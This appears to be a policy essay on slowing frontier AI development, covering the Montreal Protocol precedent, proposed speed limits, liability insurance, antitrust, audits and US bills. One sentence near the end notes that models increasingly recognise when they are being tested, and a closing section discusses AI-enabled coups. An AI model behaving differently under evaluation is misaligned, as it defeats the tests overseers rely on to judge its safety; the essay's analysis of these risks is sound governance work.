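The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. That was fairly easy because other propellants were cheap and some companies had already switched. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, had been studying replacement chemicals but wound down the work around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely and the replacements would have cost more than CFCs. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont resumed its research the next year and said it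 could have substitutes in about five years if governments created a market for them.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. At the time, companies did not yet sell substitutes for most refrigeration on a large scale. As substitutes arrived, governments tightened the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved rich countries' deadline up to 1996. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. A United Nations assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

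The treaty therefore counts as both upstream action and technical work. Substitutes for the chemicals in spray cans existed before the rule did, so it was cheap to follow. In refrigeration, the prospect of rules came first and made research into substitutes worth paying for. DuPont's decisions to stop and restart its research are good evidence of this, since they followed the outlook for regulation. But governments would probably not have agreed to a complete phase-out without signs that the substitutes would work.

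Some harm returned by other routes. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments needed another agreement in 2016 to cut them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The Montreal Protocol still prevented far more harm than these problems caused, partly because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases too.

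AI is a harder case because slowing down unilaterally looks much more costly. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reprints US government estimates that cutting CFCs would have brought the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country had joined. DuPont could also sell replacements for CFCs to its existing customers. AI developers have no such substitute to sell, because the abilities that make a system dangerous are often the ones customers pay for.

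### Agreements to slow down

An agreement on pace addresses rivalry by letting developers slow down together, but limiting one activity may shift the competition to another. In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed to stop building most battleships for ten years. They largely kept their word, but the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so they competed in those instead. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit cruisers too in 1930, and Japan left the treaty system in 1936. Even so, the pause in battleship building lasted more than a decade and saved a lot of money.

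No binding agreement limits the pace of AI. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research (Fortune, 2026). They didn't ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing belief in the industry that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that it is too risky for any company to go first.

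In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, for companies in democracies to coordinate on safety standards and limits, and for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and wider limits on pace. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

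The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and said this helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. So a leading developer can slow down by itself, though the gap between 14 and 60 days suggests that it won't slow down by much.

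How much a wait slows AI development depends on how quickly each model helps to produce its successor. If that takes 120 days, a 14-day wait lengthens each generation by at most 12%, and by less if engineers keep using the old model in the meantime. If AI shortened the work to 20 days, the same wait could add up to 70%. A short wait therefore has little effect at today's pace but could have a large one if AI began improving itself very quickly.

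Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf but warned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable.

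In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and just over half of the company's computing power serves customers. They think companies' own logs would be too easy to manipulate, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Network taps and similar tools might help with verification.

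Governments have done less than companies. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wants to use his country's 2027 G20 presidency to win support for a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. So far, neither effort includes a limit on the speed of AI development.

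### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes to third parties. Some evidence from driving suggests that liability changes behaviour. Many American states adopted no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for accidents they cause. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that road deaths rose as a result. They also found that more insurance led to more deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care.

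The main weakness of liability for catastrophes is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% yearly risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and could halve the risk for $2 billion. The precaution would save society $5 billion on average but save the company only $250 million in expected damages, so the company has little reason to take it.

Compulsory insurance could help. If the law made the company carry $500 billion of cover, and the insurer charged the expected payout, the precaution would cut the yearly premium from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, and the company would take it. With less than $400 billion of cover, the saving would still be too small. The company would also pay premiums before any disaster, which matters because a large enough catastrophe might leave no working court to sue in.

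This depends on whether the insurer can tell that the precaution halved the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews cases in which insurers funded safety research and enforced safety codes, and others in which they underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout concludes that insurers could reduce harm most where a catastrophe would hurt third parties, because customers put little pressure on companies to prevent such harm. He favours requiring only a few major developers to be insured, and only against catastrophic risks, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without a law. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, although the company did not fund the research.

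Nuclear power provides a partial precedent. American law requires reactor operators to carry insurance, and since 1975 it has made them share the cost of a large accident at any plant. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. But the law caps the operators' total liability, so the public could still bear much of the cost of the worst accidents.

Ordinary liability law already applies to AI companies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that new regulation should not weaken that law and that liability alone cannot ensure safety. No law yet requires developers to insure against catastrophe.

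### Competition law

Regulators can use competition law to shape market structure by blocking mergers or breaking companies up. The law also limits what rivals may agree to do. American courts don't readily accept safety as an excuse for avoiding competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work.

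Regulators have good reason to be suspicious when rivals agree to slow a technology. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Both cases concerned technology that protected the public.

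Amodei wrote in September that some useful coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, rejects the idea of suspending antitrust law and warns of a cartel. A narrow exemption could answer part of that objection. Since 1984, companies that notify the US government of a joint research project have faced ordinary damages instead of triple damages if a court finds that the project violates antitrust law. A similar law could let AI companies share safety findings under supervision while still barring them from discussing prices. If a regulator limits how fast companies can develop AI, they don't need an agreement among themselves, so antitrust law is less of an obstacle than it may seem.

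Changing the market's structure is a slower and less certain way to improve safety. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that governments let a few technology companies dominate the cloud services, browsers and app stores that AI now depends on. They want Congress to set up an expert agency. Such an agency could limit the power of large companies, but breaking up a leading developer could produce closely matched rivals, which may be dangerous, according to race models.

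### Licences and audits

Licences and audits affect incentives inside companies. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch may treat a safety team as an obstacle. If the company needs a licence to launch, the same manager needs the safety team's work to get one.

The US government has already used existing powers in a similar way. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. This is the clearest recent evidence that a government can change a leading developer's plans within weeks. But these interventions depended on officials' discretion, so a later administration could easily stop making them.

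Audits have advanced mainly through the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six signatories are to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Basu summed up the terms as a request that companies police themselves (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

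Who chooses and pays the auditor can make a large difference. In Gujarat, India, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors recheck a sample of the readings. These auditors reported violations much more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. Under the accord, AI companies will hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories used to.

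Auditors also need somebody to act on what they find. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. METR's evaluators can embarrass Anthropic but have no power to fine it.

### What is in force and what is proposed

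| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure: published safety frameworks and incident reports, with protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Disclosure: published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Disclosure, plus yearly independent audits |
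| White House accord | Agreed, but voluntary | Audits and board reviews without penalties |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | Outside evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Changes incentives: a licence before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Changes incentives: binding standards, liability and possible limits on growth in capabilities |
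| Manchester Compact | Proposed | Unclear until governments agree on terms |

Disclosure can change incentives indirectly. A court could hold a company to the safety framework it published, and customers or employees could leave. But the evidence that customers respond to disclosure is mixed, even where they bear the harm themselves. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning after Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades. Daniel Ho and colleagues later found that an unrelated salmonella outbreak probably explained the result. Customers have less reason to respond when most of the danger falls on other people.

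The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For these developers, the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue. The Illinois audits may do more, since an outsider will check whether companies follow their own rules.

Congress has moved slowly on AI legislation, but its proposals on state laws changed between June and December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act was still meant to set uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte,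 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By December, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three. The act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

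The current Congress ends in early January, so members will have to introduce the proposals again. Democrats will then control both houses (Parekh 2026, *AI*), but President Trump could veto a bill. If the SAFE AI Act became law in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a day to say hello. The bill's emergency powers would take effect sooner, so they may be its most valuable part.

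A federal law that requires reports and audits seems fairly likely within a few years. Its chance of passing seems well above the 10% that made upstream work a poor choice in the earlier break-even example. A law that limits speed is much less certain.

### Ways round the rules

Fundamental cause theory applies to rules as well as to technical fixes, since a company under pressure to release early may look for a way around either. For example, the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases a model, but a company could still use an unapproved model in-house to speed up its own research, which is where the danger of self-improving AI would arise. The SAFE AI Act also requires tests before internal use.

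By this standard, liability has an advantage over most rules, since a company owes damages however the harm came about. It would be the best of these options if companies could pay for the worst harms and courts could always work out who caused them. A limit on the speed of development also reduces the pressure to take shortcuts, because a company gains less from one if it has to wait anyway. But regulators have to measure speed, and developers can make progress in ways the measure doesn't capture.

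Rules that depend on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, already have this problem. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that.

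A company that has trained one model above the line still counts as a frontier developer under the law, and Anthropic's most capable models may well be above it. But the duties that apply to each new frontier model wouldn't cover models below it. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, points out that the disclosure also weakens proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If developers can build dangerous systems with less computing power, inspectors will have to watch many more places.

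There is no sign that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid regulation. Better methods reduce the computing power a given ability requires, and every developer wants to save money. If the requirement fell by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in two years. It could then fall below a fixed threshold even if nobody was trying to evade the rule.

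Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but that would cover more small companies. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October with a threshold of 10²⁵, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that it would eventually cover startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A threshold based on revenue is harder to stay below by accident, but it misses a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Testing a model's capabilities would measure the danger more directly, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Using several triggers and letting a regulator revise them every year would probably work better than any single number.

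### Fewer developers and more concentrated power

Regulation can reduce the number of developers even when nobody intends it to. If complying with a licence costs $20 million a year, the cost is 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.04% for one with $50 billion. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry shapes to serve itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Critics on the left have similar doubts. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that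 Amodei wants to slow.

Others have accused Anthropic of asking for too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the company's October draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Both complaints could be right, since a company can gain from burdening its competitors and from having light rules for itself. Neither shows that a speed limit would fail, because a wait of 60 to 90 days would hold back the leading company too, and probably more than a competitor with no new model to use. The complaints are a better argument for keeping companies out of decisions about details such as thresholds and exemptions.

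The larger worry is that the remaining developers could misuse their power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, whom advanced AI could replace. The danger is greatest if a few people control the best systems and nobody else has anything comparable. Better alignment would not remove this danger, because the AI would be doing what its controllers wanted.

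Suppose that merging every developer into one national project cut the chance of a catastrophic accident from 10% to 6%. If a permanent seizure of power would be about as bad, the merger would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a seizure by less than four percentage points. Nobody can estimate either figure with much confidence, which is a good reason to prefer measures that slow the race without removing competitors. A common speed limit or an insurer that developers own together could do this. Mergers remove competitors, and expensive licences might too.
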